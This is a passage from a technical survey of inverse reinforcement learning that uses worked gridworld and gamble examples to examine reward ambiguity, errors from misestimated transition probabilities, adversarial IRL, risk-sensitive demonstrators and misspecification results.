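Few experimenters can set transition probabilities freely, so Amin and Singh also consider one who can only add walls to a 10 × 10 maze where every move succeeds. These deterministic mazes can reveal more about the relative sizes of rewards than a choice between immediate prizes can, because the demonstrator discounts distant prizes. If γ is 0.8 and the demonstrator prefers a prize seven steps closer, that prize must be worth more than 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of the distant one. But because delays come in whole steps, they allow comparisons only with powers of γ, whereas gambles allow finer comparisons because they can have any odds.

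In their simulations, one cell was worth 10, five cells were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. They measured the largest error in any cell's recovered reward. They first tried 100 mazes individually, with various settings of the IRL method, and the lowest error was above 5. They then had an algorithm choose a sequence of mazes, each time picking the one that would eliminate the largest volume of remaining rewards in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the average error was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The algorithm reached 0.97 after 16 mazes.

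In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) examine why some layouts are more informative than others. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, here the colours of the cells. Behaviour in one layout gives evidence only about how the feature totals of routes in that layout compare. If another layout allows new kinds of comparison, some wrong reward will fit all feedback from the first layout but fail in the second.

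In one pair of small gridworlds with white and grey cells, every reward that fitted the optimal behaviour in the first layout also fitted in the second, but some rewards that fitted in the second did not fit in the first. Someone who used only the second layout could therefore recover a reward that fails in the first. The researchers also sampled 200 layouts of 2 × 3 cells and worked out which rewards fitted the optimal behaviour in each. The range of fitting rewards was narrow in some layouts and much wider in others. Layouts with more grey cells tended to leave more ambiguity, because their optimal routes had similar feature totals.

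Larian and colleagues then generated 50 gridworld layouts of 6 × 6 cells with the same reward weights and held out 10 for testing. Their algorithm lists every constraint that feedback in the remaining 40 could place on the weights. It picks layouts until they cover the list, then picks demonstrations within them. Over ten runs, it used 4.3 layouts on average, and the learned rewards lost no value in the held-out layouts. With the same budget, uniformly sampled demonstrations came from 5.2 layouts on average and led to worse policies.

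These results show that a few layouts can contain all the information available in a large collection, but not that an observer could find those layouts, because the algorithm models a teacher who already knows the true reward. The experiment also varied the layout but not the slip probability, since all transitions were deterministic.

### Combining imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrators who make different mistakes can narrow the ambiguity within a single environment. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows an upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The observer can then rule out every reward under which any demonstrator's shortfall would exceed the bound. The remaining rewards form the feasible reward set, which can only shrink as demonstrators are added.

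They tested the method in a deterministic 20 × 20 gridworld with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent to other cells. In the harder of two experiments, each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers recorded 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and averaged the results over 20 random maps. They scored a recovered reward by how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best return under that reward:

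| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feasible reward set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| MaxEnt IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

MaxEnt IRL barely improved because it fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, and every demonstrator in the pool missed most of the portals. In an easier experiment, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. The feasible-set method went from 0.428 to 0.002, and MaxEnt IRL from 0.594 to 0.330.

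A constant reward would get a perfect score of 0, so the researchers avoid constant rewards by choosing, from the feasible set, the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. Even so, a low score shows only that the optimal behaviour does well under the recovered reward, and many wrong rewards have that property. The method also depends on the bounds, because a bound that is too tight can exclude the true reward and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing.

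A demonstrator who knows about only one portal behaves optimally for a grid that contains only that portal. So an observer who knew which portals each demonstrator was aware of could treat the data as optimal behaviour in 20 different environments, and would not need the bounds.

### Does the reward stay fixed?

All the methods that compare environments assume the reward stays the same when the environment changes. In the two rooms, the observer can be unable to detect that this assumption is false. Suppose being in B is worth 1 at p = 0.1 but 2 at p = 0.3, perhaps because a slippery floor makes the demonstrator value a safe room more. The log-odds are then 0.72 in both environments, so the observer infers the rival reward, which fits perfectly.

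Two other failures produce the same data. The demonstrator may choose more carefully on the slippery floor, so that λ falls from 1 to 0.5, or it may not have noticed that the floor is more slippery and still act as if p were 0.1. The observer can check using a third environment, with p = 0.2. The rival reward predicts log-odds of 0.72 there. A demonstrator who cares only about being in B, knows the slip probability and has λ = 1 would have log-odds of 0.54 if B is worth 1 and 1.08 if it is worth 2.

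The assumption that the reward stays the same across environments is more plausible for one demonstrator whose surroundings change than for two people in different places, who may want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest using a single demonstrator who adapts to a changing environment, as investors do. They also mention robotics, where researchers routinely vary friction or the mass of objects while keeping the task the same.

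Even if the agent's preferences are fixed, r(s,a) can change between environments when the reward depends on where the agent lands. If the reward depends only on the landing room, this change is harmless because the inferred reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping. For example, a reward of 1 for landing in B gives log-odds of 0.8 and 0.4, from which the observer infers a reward of 1.11 for starting a step in B.

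The result is worse if the demonstrator receives 1 only for aiming for B and succeeding. The log-odds are then 0.9 and 0.7, and the observer infers b = 0.5 and d = 0.56. In a new environment where both aims always lead to B, the demonstrator would aim for B 73 percent of the time, but the inferred reward predicts 62 percent. The observer could not have detected this error from the first two environments' data.

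*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) relaxes the assumption by splitting the reward into two parts. One is specific to the task and known to the observer, such as a reward for parking a car. The other is unknown but stays the same across tasks, such as the driver's concern for pedestrians. If the observer can choose the task rewards, it can measure the unknown part without gambles. In each state, the demonstrator can either stay or move to a reference state worth 0, and the observer varies the task reward for staying until the choice switches. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven tasks determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are. Because the task reward has known units, this method also determines the scale of the unknown rewards.

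An observer who can't choose the tasks has no such guarantee, since the same task might come up every time. Amin and colleagues instead bound the number of mistakes made by an agent that acts for the person and sees a demonstration after each serious error. For d unknown rewards and a tolerance of ε, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), whatever the order of the tasks. The agent can therefore make few mistakes without identifying the reward.

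## Estimating the transition probabilities from data

In most of the calculations so far, the observer knew the true slip probability. An observer who has to estimate it can infer the wrong reward if the estimate is wrong, and the demonstrator's choices may still fit that reward and estimate perfectly.

### From a wrong slip to a wrong reward

Suppose the reward in the two rooms depends only on the room, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. If B is worth Δ more than A, the demonstrator's log-odds of aiming for B are 0.9(1 − 2p)Δ. An observer who assumes a slip probability of p′ sets the same log-odds equal to 0.9(1 − 2p′)Δ′ and gets

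Δ′ = Δ × (1 − 2p) / (1 − 2p′)

Ignoring a slip probability of 0.1 therefore shrinks the inferred gap to 0.8 of the true one, and ignoring a probability of 0.3 shrinks it to 0.4. With slips, the demonstrator's aim has less effect on where it ends up, so its choices become more even, and an observer who doesn't know about the slips mistakes this for a weak preference.

The wrong reward gap and the wrong slip probability together reproduce the demonstrator's choices exactly. The error shows up when someone corrects the slip probability but keeps the reward. With a gap of 0.4 and the correct p of 0.3, the predicted frequency of aiming for B is 53.6 percent, but the true frequency is 58.9 percent.

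The formula applies to methods that fit the demonstrator's choices. MCE IRL, in its usual form, matches feature totals instead, which here means the share of steps spent in B. A wrong slip then does more damage, because the model has to explain the slips as choices:

| True slip | Assumed slip | Gap inferred from aims | Gap inferred from time in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
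| 0.3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.00 | 4.72 |

The error changes only the scale of the inferred rewards when there are two rooms, but it can reverse the order of the outcomes when there are more. The agent between the prize and the pit steps right 89 percent of the time at p = 0.5. An observer who assumes that moves never slip would conclude that the prize is worth 2.5 less than the floor on the right, when it is worth 5 more. The observer would also rate the floor below the agent 5 points lower than the floor on the right, although the two are equally good.

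If the slip probability is the same everywhere, the observer can easily estimate it by counting misses. At p = 0.1, estimating both p and the reward gap from the same 880 choices raises the gap's standard error only from 0.1 to 0.103. Estimation is harder when every state and action has its own transition probabilities, because demonstrators avoid bad actions. At p = 0.2, the agent beside the pit aims for the pit about once in 350,000 moves, so a recording is unlikely to show what happens when it does.

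If the demonstrator is mistaken about the slip probability, the formula should use the demonstrator's believed value instead of p. For example, if the true probability is 0.3 but the demonstrator believes it is 0, an observer who measures it exactly and uses 0.3 will overestimate the gap by a factor of 2.5.

### Estimating rewards and transitions together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, treat three things as unknown: the reward, the real transition probabilities, and the demonstrator's beliefs about them. Apart from the starting state, the log-likelihood of a recording is

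Σ log π(a|s) + Σ log T(s′|s,a)

The policy π depends on the reward and the beliefs, while T describes the real environment. The algorithm starts with rough transition probabilities estimated from counts. It then solves the soft Bellman equations, computes how each Q-value responds to a small change in each parameter, and moves all the parameters in the direction that makes the recording more likely. Changing a believed transition probability shifts weight between next states of different value and also changes the Q-values of earlier actions that lead there. The algorithm adds up these effects by iteration, which converges because γ is below 1.

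This method has an advantage over counting because it uses the demonstrator's choices as evidence about transitions. If a demonstrator takes a long detour around a forest, moves in the forest probably fail often, even if the recording contains few such moves.

Joint estimation doesn't work in the two rooms because the choices determine only the product of Δ and 1 − 2p, where p is the slip probability the demonstrator believes. The recording is equally likely under a gap of 1 with a believed slip probability of 0.1, a gap of 0.8 with a believed slip probability of 0, and a gap of 2 with a believed slip probability of 0.3. Counting misses determines the real slip probability but not the believed one. Estimating both the gap and the believed slip probability requires more structure, such as a few reward features shared by many states, or the assumption that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct.

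In their test, Herman and colleagues turned a satellite image into a grid in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put. On open terrain, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes to one side. In the forest, it succeeds with probability 0.3 and otherwise ends at random in one of the other possible cells. The reward has two features, the brightness of the image and a bonus for the goal, each with a weight of 6. The algorithm had to estimate these two weights and 45 transition parameters, which all cells of the same terrain share.

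The joint method predicted new demonstrations better than MCE IRL with counted transitions, and the difference was statistically significant with more than three demonstrations. It also estimated the transition probabilities more accurately. The researchers then applied the learned reward and transition model to a second satellite image, where the advantage was significant with more than 12 demonstrations.

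The abstract also reports more accurate reward functions, but the plots show only the likelihood of demonstrations and the errors in the transitions and the policy. Since the reward and the transition model were both transferred to the new image, errors in the two that cancelled in the first image could have cancelled again. The test also assumed that the demonstrator knew the true transition probabilities, so it did not distinguish the demonstrator's beliefs about the transitions from the true probabilities.

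### Adversarial IRL and the sampled next state

Solving the Bellman equations with an explicit transition model is often impractical in large environments. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) proposed a method that needs only sampled steps. They report that it recovers rewards that are robust to changes in dynamics and that it greatly outperformed earlier methods when the environment changed.

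The method's classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator rather than from an imitator with policy π:

D(s,a,s′) = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), where f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

As before, g is the reward and h is a potential. The imitator's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), the score plus an entropy bonus. If the imitator copies the demonstrator perfectly, the best classifier outputs 1/2 at every step, so f equals log π(a|s). For a soft-optimal demonstrator with λ = 1, this is Q(s,a) − V(s).

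When outcomes are certain, Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s). This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V fit perfectly. In the two rooms with p = 0 and a reward gap of 1, the scores for landing in B and in A must differ by 0.9, so h(B) − h(A) = 1. The score for landing in a given room must also be the same from either starting room, so g(B) − g(A) = 1.

In larger environments, the same separation requires the conditions given earlier: a state-only reward, deterministic transitions, linked states and a perfect fit. Gleave and Toyer note that training is not guaranteed to reach the global optimum, and they could not determine whether standard benchmarks such as the MuJoCo robot simulations and Atari games satisfy the linked-states condition.

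The argument fails when transitions are random because the Bellman equation contains the average of V over possible next states, while f contains h at the state that actually came next. If the demonstrator aims for B and slips, its score is lower than if it had reached B, even though it made the same choice.

At p = 0.1, the classifier therefore cannot produce the two scores that a perfect fit requires, −0.397 and −1.117. If the imitator is already a perfect copy, the best scores the classifier can produce are −0.43 for landing in B and −0.99 for landing in A. The implied reward gap is 0.61 instead of 1. An imitator trained on it would aim for B 61 percent of the time instead of 67, so further training pulls the imitator away from the correct policy.

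*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a general form of the reward, g(s,a), that depends on the action. This form makes a perfect fit possible again, but it yields the wrong reward. The score for aiming for B has to be −0.397 whether the demonstrator lands in A or in B, so the potential h must be the same in both rooms. That makes g(s,a) equal to the rival reward, log π(a|s), plus a constant.

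### Shaping with a learned transition model

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, replace the sampled next state with an average. They train a transition model T̂ on the steps the imitator takes and use the score

f(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ T̂(s′|s,a) φ(s′) − φ(s)

where R is the learned reward and φ the potential. If T̂ is accurate, the intended reward with φ = V gives exactly Q(s,a) − V(s), even when transitions are random. This removes the misfit.

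The ambiguity remains because, as in Cao and colleagues' formula, every choice of φ has its own reward that fits perfectly, and φ = 0 gives the rival reward. The classifier's loss is the same for all of them, so the learned reward depends on things like the networks' starting values. In the two rooms, restricting R to the state would remove the ambiguity, but Zhan and colleagues let R depend on the action.

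Their reward-error bound has a similar limitation. Let ε bound the error in the learned transition probabilities, measured as total variation distance. For every reward that explains the demonstrator under the true probabilities, some reward that explains it under the learned ones differs from it by at most

γ/(1 − γ) × |S| × ε × R_max

where |S| is the number of states and R_max the largest possible reward. The proof keeps the value function fixed and swaps one set of transition probabilities for the other. So the theorem shows that a reward close to the intended one exists among the candidates, but not that the algorithm finds it.

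The bound is also very loose. For an observer who ignores a slip of 0.1 in the two rooms, the partner reward that the proof constructs differs from the intended reward by only 0.09, but the bound is 1.8, which is more than the range of the reward. In MuJoCo the state is continuous, so |S| is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

The experiments give more support to the method, at least for imitation. Zhan and colleagues added Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 to five MuJoCo tasks without telling the learner. With 100 demonstrations, the best average returns on four of them were:

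| Task | Demonstrator | Adversarial IRL | Zhan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 1,490 | 2,790 | 2,821 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,121 | 556 | 1,108 |
| Walker2d | 3,295 | 1,741 | 3,311 |
| InvertedDoublePendulum | 108 | 151 | 198 |

On the fifth, InvertedPendulum, every method scored 1,000. The new method needed only 1 million training steps on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, while adversarial IRL needed 10 million. With only 10 demonstrations, the new method scored 2,509 on Walker2d, compared with 1,171 for adversarial IRL.

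Some of this comes from the artificial training data that the transition model also generates for the imitator. In a separate run on Hopper with 1,000 demonstrations, the method scored 2,799 with the artificial data and 2,695 without it. Adversarial IRL reached 2,744 with the same number of demonstrations and its longer training. On this task, the sampled next state seems to have slowed adversarial IRL's training more than it reduced final performance.

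The quality of the transition model matters too. On noisy HalfCheetah, returns rose as larger networks reduced the model's error. On HalfCheetah without noise, the method scored 6,510, well below the 10,102 of discriminator actor-critic, which doesn't learn a transition model. Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors in their model.

They also tested two Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the previous action in place of the chosen one. After 400,000 training steps, their method scored 323 on SpaceInvaders, compared with 148 for a version of adversarial IRL adapted to images and 446 for the demonstrator. On BattleZone, their method scored 14,400, the adversarial IRL baseline 1,200 and the demonstrator 22,300. The baseline had no learned model of the game, so these results don't isolate the effect of the shaping term.

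Zhan and colleagues conclude from the MuJoCo results that their approach recovers the reward function more closely. None of their tests can establish this, because they measure return. They never compare the recovered reward with the true one, although both benchmarks have known reward functions. The rival reward would also produce good imitation. In Hopper, an even simpler reward may be enough. Gleave and Toyer cite a finding that a fixed positive reward for every step until the robot falls is sufficient for seemingly competent behaviour. The Hopper returns are almost twice the demonstrator's, which faithful copying would not produce.

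### What finite-sample guarantees cover

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the transition probabilities are known and that the reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that the squared error in the estimated weights, measured by the curvature of the loss, shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n recorded trajectories. The estimate converges to the weights that would fit best with unlimited data. These are the intended weights if the demonstrator is soft-optimal for such a reward and the data can identify it. Otherwise, the estimate converges to a wrong reward at the same rate.

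Random transitions also make feature matching and maximum likelihood differ in a finite sample. They differ by the sum of terms V(s′) − E[V(s′)], which measures the demonstrator's luck. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer.

A one-move version of the two rooms shows how much this can matter. The demonstrator starts in A, moves once, and receives 1 if it lands in B, with no discounting. Matching feature totals means matching how often it landed in B, and maximum likelihood means counting how often it aimed there. To estimate the reward with a standard error of 0.1, an observer who knows p needs roughly this many recordings:

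| Slip probability | Matching landings | Counting aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 510 | 510 |
| 0.1 | 1,210 | 730 |
| 0.3 | 16,800 | 2,600 |

Counting aims is more efficient because it excludes the randomness of transitions. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the likelihood problem is in general no longer convex when transitions are random, so a search may stop at a poor solution. The guarantee that every local maximum is global relied on outcomes occurring in exactly their true proportions. It is not known whether any algorithm is both statistically optimal and fast enough to run in random environments, even for small tables of states.

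Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the demonstrator's policy from one long recording. They don't restrict the reward to a few features, so they need another way to choose among the rewards compatible with that policy. They select the one with the smallest mean squared value over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. They present this as a way to pick one representative, which need not be the intended reward.

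In the two rooms at p = 0.1, their representative gives 0.33 for being in B and 0.48 for aiming for B. If the same demonstrator moves to a floor with p = 0.3, the reward for being in B falls to 0.11, although the demonstrator's preferences haven't changed. The next table shows the rewards that several methods would return with unlimited data from p = 0.1, and the frequency each reward predicts at p = 0.3, where the true frequency is 58.9 percent.

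| Method | Being in B | Aiming for B | Aims for B at p = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum likelihood, room-only reward, correct slip | 1 | 0 | 58.9% |
| Maximum likelihood, room-only reward, slip ignored | 0.8 | 0 | 57.2% |
| Belomestny and colleagues | 0.33 | 0.48 | 64.6% |
| Adversarial IRL with g(s,a), perfect fit | 0 | 0.72 | 67.3% |
| Zhan and colleagues, perfect fit | any d | 0.72(1 − d) | any value |

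The first row is correct because the intended reward depends only on the room. Ignoring the slip does less harm here than choosing the wrong representative.

Belomestny and colleagues prove that the squared error for their chosen representative reward falls roughly as 1/N after N steps if the policy belongs to a class with a fixed number of parameters. Because consecutive steps are correlated, the bound effectively divides N by the time it takes for the state to become nearly independent of the starting point. Convergence is slower if the observer knows only that the Q-values vary smoothly with a continuous state. For example, with four state dimensions and twice-differentiable Q-values, a hundred times more data reduces the squared error by about a factor of ten.

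They also cover unknown transition probabilities, using a second recording and a finite set of basis functions to approximate the transitions. The total error then comes from the estimated policy, the limited set of basis functions, the use of the estimated policy in place of the true one when averaging over actions, and the noise of the algorithm that solves the resulting equations. More data reduces all of these except the error from the basis functions, which shrinks only when the observer adds more of them. One term in the bound contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 10,000 at γ = 0.9, so the theorem establishes convergence but doesn't help much in planning how much data to collect. The error is also averaged over what the demonstrator does, so an action it takes once in 350,000 moves barely affects the result.

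## Allowing for the demonstrator's attitude to risk

Nearly all the methods described so far assume that the demonstrator maximises expected total reward, with or without an entropy bonus. (MaxEnt IRL in effect assumes a taste for risk, because its modelled agent can partly choose how chance events turn out.) Suppose a demonstrator takes a sure prize of 40 instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing. If the demonstrator maximises expected reward and winning nothing has a reward of 0, the choice implies that r(40) is at least half of r(100), although 40 is less than half of 100 in money. The choice could mean that the demonstrator gets less out of each extra unit of money, or that it values every unit equally but dislikes gambling. In a slippery gridworld every move has an uncertain outcome, so the same ambiguity applies to any reward inferred there.

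### One choice and many

Two hypothetical demonstrators, Ana and Ben, are choosing between gambles for money. Ana's reward for each prize is the square root of the money, and she maximises the expected sum of these rewards. Ben values every unit of money equally, but he maximises the expected square root of his total winnings, which makes him averse to variation in the total.

In a single choice, Ana and Ben behave identically. Both score the sure 40 at 6.32 and the gamble at ½ × 10 = 5. Both would gamble if the chance of winning exceeded 0.63. For either of them, Amin and Singh's search over gambles would set the value of 40 at 63 percent of the value of 100. This figure predicts all their single choices among gambles over these prizes, so the risk-neutral conclusion causes no errors there.

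This becomes a problem when rewards add up. Suppose Ana and Ben can each choose either one prize of 100 or two prizes of 40 in a row, with no randomness or discounting. Ana's utility is the square root of each prize, so she takes the two 40s, which give her a total utility of 12.65 instead of 10. Ben values prizes at their face value, so he takes the 100 over a total of 80. An observer who had concluded that the large prize is worth at most twice the small one would be right about Ana but wrong about Ben, who values it 2.5 times as much.

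Ben's choices also depend on what he has already won. With 1,000 in hand, he scores the sure 40 at √1040 = 32.25 and the gamble at 32.39, so he gambles. If he knows he will face the original choice twice, he gambles in the first round, because his expected score is then 9.20, compared with 9.08 if he takes the sure 40 first. He gambles again if he wins and takes the sure 40 if he loses. No reward that depends only on the current prize can explain this, even if it differs between rounds, because Ben's second choice depends on the result of the first.

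An observer can correct the model by adding the running total to the state and making the square root of the final total the reward at the end. But the number of possible totals can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly when an ordinary reward can express a risk-sensitive task, and in most cases it cannot.

### Inferring a utility for the total

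*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) uses two functions to describe a demonstrator like Ben. A reward r describes the task, and an increasing utility function U describes the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The demonstrator maximises the expected value of U(total reward). If U is a straight line, the demonstrator's behaviour is ordinary hard-optimal behaviour. If U flattens out, as the square root does, the demonstrator avoids risk, and if it steepens, the demonstrator seeks risk.

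To see whether people behave this way, the researchers asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step environment with monetary rewards. The participants knew all the probabilities and answered separately for each state, step and amount already earned. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on the amount earned. An ordinary IRL model cannot represent such a policy unless its state includes that amount. But the choices were hypothetical, and careless answers would also have looked like dependence on earnings.

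Lazzati and Metelli take the reward as known and infer only the utility. Even then, many utilities can fit the demonstrator's behaviour in a single environment. If U(0) = 0, choosing a sure 40 over a 0.5 chance of 100 shows only that U(40) is at least half of U(100), so the ratio of U(40) to U(100) could be 0.55 or 0.9. If the chance of winning rises to 0.7, a demonstrator with a ratio of 0.55 gambles, while one with a ratio of 0.9 still takes the 40. Varying the odds and the prizes therefore narrows the range. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the utility is unique if the observer sees all the optimal policies for every possible set of transition probabilities and rewards, which is far more data than anyone will have. Inferring r and U together is harder still, and they do not solve that problem.

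Their model suggests a way to start on the joint problem. When outcomes are certain, the utility function U has no effect on which option is best, because an increasing function never changes which total is largest. Choices between certain outcomes, such as one reward of 100 or two rewards of 40, therefore give evidence about the reward alone. Choices between uncertain outcomes can then reveal U.

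### Pessimism about the odds

Risk aversion can also take the form of distorted probabilities. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) motivates this with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in unknown proportions. People offered $10 for drawing red prefer the first urn, and they also prefer it when offered $10 for drawing black. No reward for the $10 can explain both choices, because there is only one prize and people prefer the known urn whichever colour wins it.

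In the model that Singh and colleagues use, the demonstrator considers a set of probability distributions, called a risk envelope, and judges each action by its highest expected cost under any distribution in the set. The demonstrator is risk-neutral if the envelope contains only the true distribution, and considers only the worst possible outcome if it contains every distribution. A third demonstrator, Carl, values money as Ben does but thinks that the chance of winning the gamble lies anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. He therefore values the gamble at 0.3 × 100 = 30 and takes the sure 40. Conditional value at risk, a measure common in finance, is a special case in which the demonstrator averages over only a fixed share of the worst outcomes. Someone who averages over the worst 70 percent values the gamble at 28.6.

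Three choices are enough to tell Ana, Ben and Carl apart:

| Choice | Ana (curved reward) | Ben (averse to variation in the total) | Carl (pessimistic about odds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure 40, or an even chance of 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| One 100, or two 40s, all certain | Two 40s | 100 | 100 |
| Sure 40, or an even chance of 100, with 1,000 already won | 40 | Gamble | 40 |

Inferring a cost and an envelope together raises a new ambiguity, because expected cost contains the product of a probability and a cost weight. A probability of 0.35 and a weight of 100 give the same product as a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 70. Singh and colleagues bound these products, then separate the probabilities from the weights using the fact that probabilities add up to 1. They tested this on single decisions in a randomly generated system with three possible disturbances and three cost features.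 With 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones. When they gave the algorithm the cost, about 20 demonstrations were enough to find the envelope.

They then tested ten people, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a driving simulator to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the car in front did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The participants knew the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After about a minute of practice, each drove for one minute to train the models and another to test them. The cost was a weighted sum of six features, including penalties for getting too close, falling behind and accelerating jerkily. The comparison model used the same features but minimised expected cost under the true probabilities.

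The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten participants, reducing the error by 2.6 to 22.0 percent, with an average of 10.6 percent. The reduction was largest for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind. This driver's inferred envelope put the probability of braking between about 0.5 and 0.85, when the true probability was 0.3. For participant 4, who followed at about three car lengths and seemed risk-neutral, the distance error fell by only 2.6 percent and the error in relative speed rose by 0.3 percent.

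The difference matters for a robot or self-driving car that has to anticipate people. At one point participant 2 was less than four car lengths from the car in front. The risk-sensitive model assigned a probability of about 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model spread its predictions widely, including over paths that closed the gap.

However, the experiment does not distinguish a dislike of risk from a mistaken belief about the odds. Participant 2 may have believed that the car in front braked more often than it did, much as a demonstrator can be wrong about slips. A risk-neutral driver with that belief would also hang back. The comparison model had to use the true probabilities, so some of the improvement over it may come from modelling the drivers' beliefs more accurately. Telling participants the odds, or asking them to estimate the odds afterwards, would help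 separate the two explanations.

Ordinary driving may also leave parts of the envelope untested. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) choose disturbances likely to expose the envelope's unknown boundaries and ask the expert to respond to them. Their method converged faster and with less variance than existing risk-sensitive algorithms.

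### Gains, losses and reference points

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, adds another complication. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, give losses more weight than equal gains, and distort probabilities.

Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a sure prize of 40 and a gamble with an even chance of 100 or nothing. It measures gains and losses from what it expects to receive, counts each unit lost twice as heavily as a unit gained, and has no other bias. If it expects 0, the sure prize is worth 40 and the gamble 50, so it gambles. If it expects 40, the sure prize is worth 0, but the gamble offers an even chance of gaining 60 or losing 40, worth 30 − 40 = −10, so it takes the sure prize. If it expects 100, the sure prize is a loss of 60, worth −120, and the gamble is worth −100,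 so it gambles again. The prizes and odds are the same in all three cases, so an observer who doesn't know what the demonstrator expected would have to explain the switches with a different reward each time.

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) give a gradient method for inferring the parameters of risk-sensitive preferences. It works with value functions that keep the basic shape found in behavioural research. They tested it on agents that followed several behavioural models, in a gridworld and in a model of a ride-sharing passenger whose environment they estimated from real data. The tests show that the method can find risk parameters when given a suitable form for them. Singh and colleagues object that the form of the utility and the risk measure must be specified in advance, which is hard to justify in most applications, and that every gradient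 step requires solving the planning problem again.

### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

People are unlikely to match any of these models exactly, so it matters which mismatches leave the inferred reward usable. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for three models: hard-optimality, the soft-optimality of MCE IRL, and Boltzmann rationality, which is the exponential rule of Bayesian IRL. They assume unlimited data and ask whether every reward that fits must have the same best policies as the true reward, or must rank all policies in the same order.

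The Boltzmann model is the most robust. It yields the correct optimal policies if, in every state, the demonstrator takes the best actions most often and takes every other action with some positive probability. For example, suppose a demonstrator takes the better of two actions 90 percent of the time, however small its advantage. With an exponential scale of 1, the model infers an advantage of log 9 ≈ 2.2 in every state, which is the wrong size but still identifies the better action.

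A risk-averse demonstrator can violate this condition. Ben takes the sure 40 more often than the gamble, although the gamble has the higher expected total, so the model infers the wrong best action. If the sure prize were 60, he would take it even if he were not risk-averse, and the model would infer his best action correctly despite the mismatch.

Getting λ wrong is harmless for a different reason: it only rescales the inferred reward, so the ordering of policies is unaffected. The guarantees are:

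| What the observer gets wrong | Boltzmann | MCE IRL | Hard-optimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount of choice noise | Ordering of policies is right | Ordering of policies is right | No guarantee |
| Choice rule, but best actions are still the most frequent | Best policies are right | No general guarantee | No guarantee |
| Discount factor | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Transition probabilities | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

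A nearly correct discount factor or transition model need not give a nearly correct reward, although Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that it would. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, uses the STARC distance, which is 0 for rewards that order all policies alike, 1 for rewards that order them oppositely, and about 0.5 for most unrelated pairs. For all three models of the demonstrator, they prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true rewards, as long as actions make some difference to where the agent goes. The same is true of any error in the transition probabilities.

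Both proofs use a change to the reward that cannot be detected from the demonstrator's behaviour. The first uses shaping and the second uses redistribution. Each proof scales up the change until the part that no longer cancels outweighs the demonstrator's real preferences.

Long delays can produce large errors without such contrived rewards. Suppose a demonstrator with γ = 0.99 is indifferent between a prize worth 1 now and another prize in 100 steps. The later prize must be worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰ = 2.7, but an observer who assumes γ = 0.98 infers that it is worth 7.5. Published estimates of human discount rates vary widely, as Skalse and Abate note, so an error of this size is easy to make.

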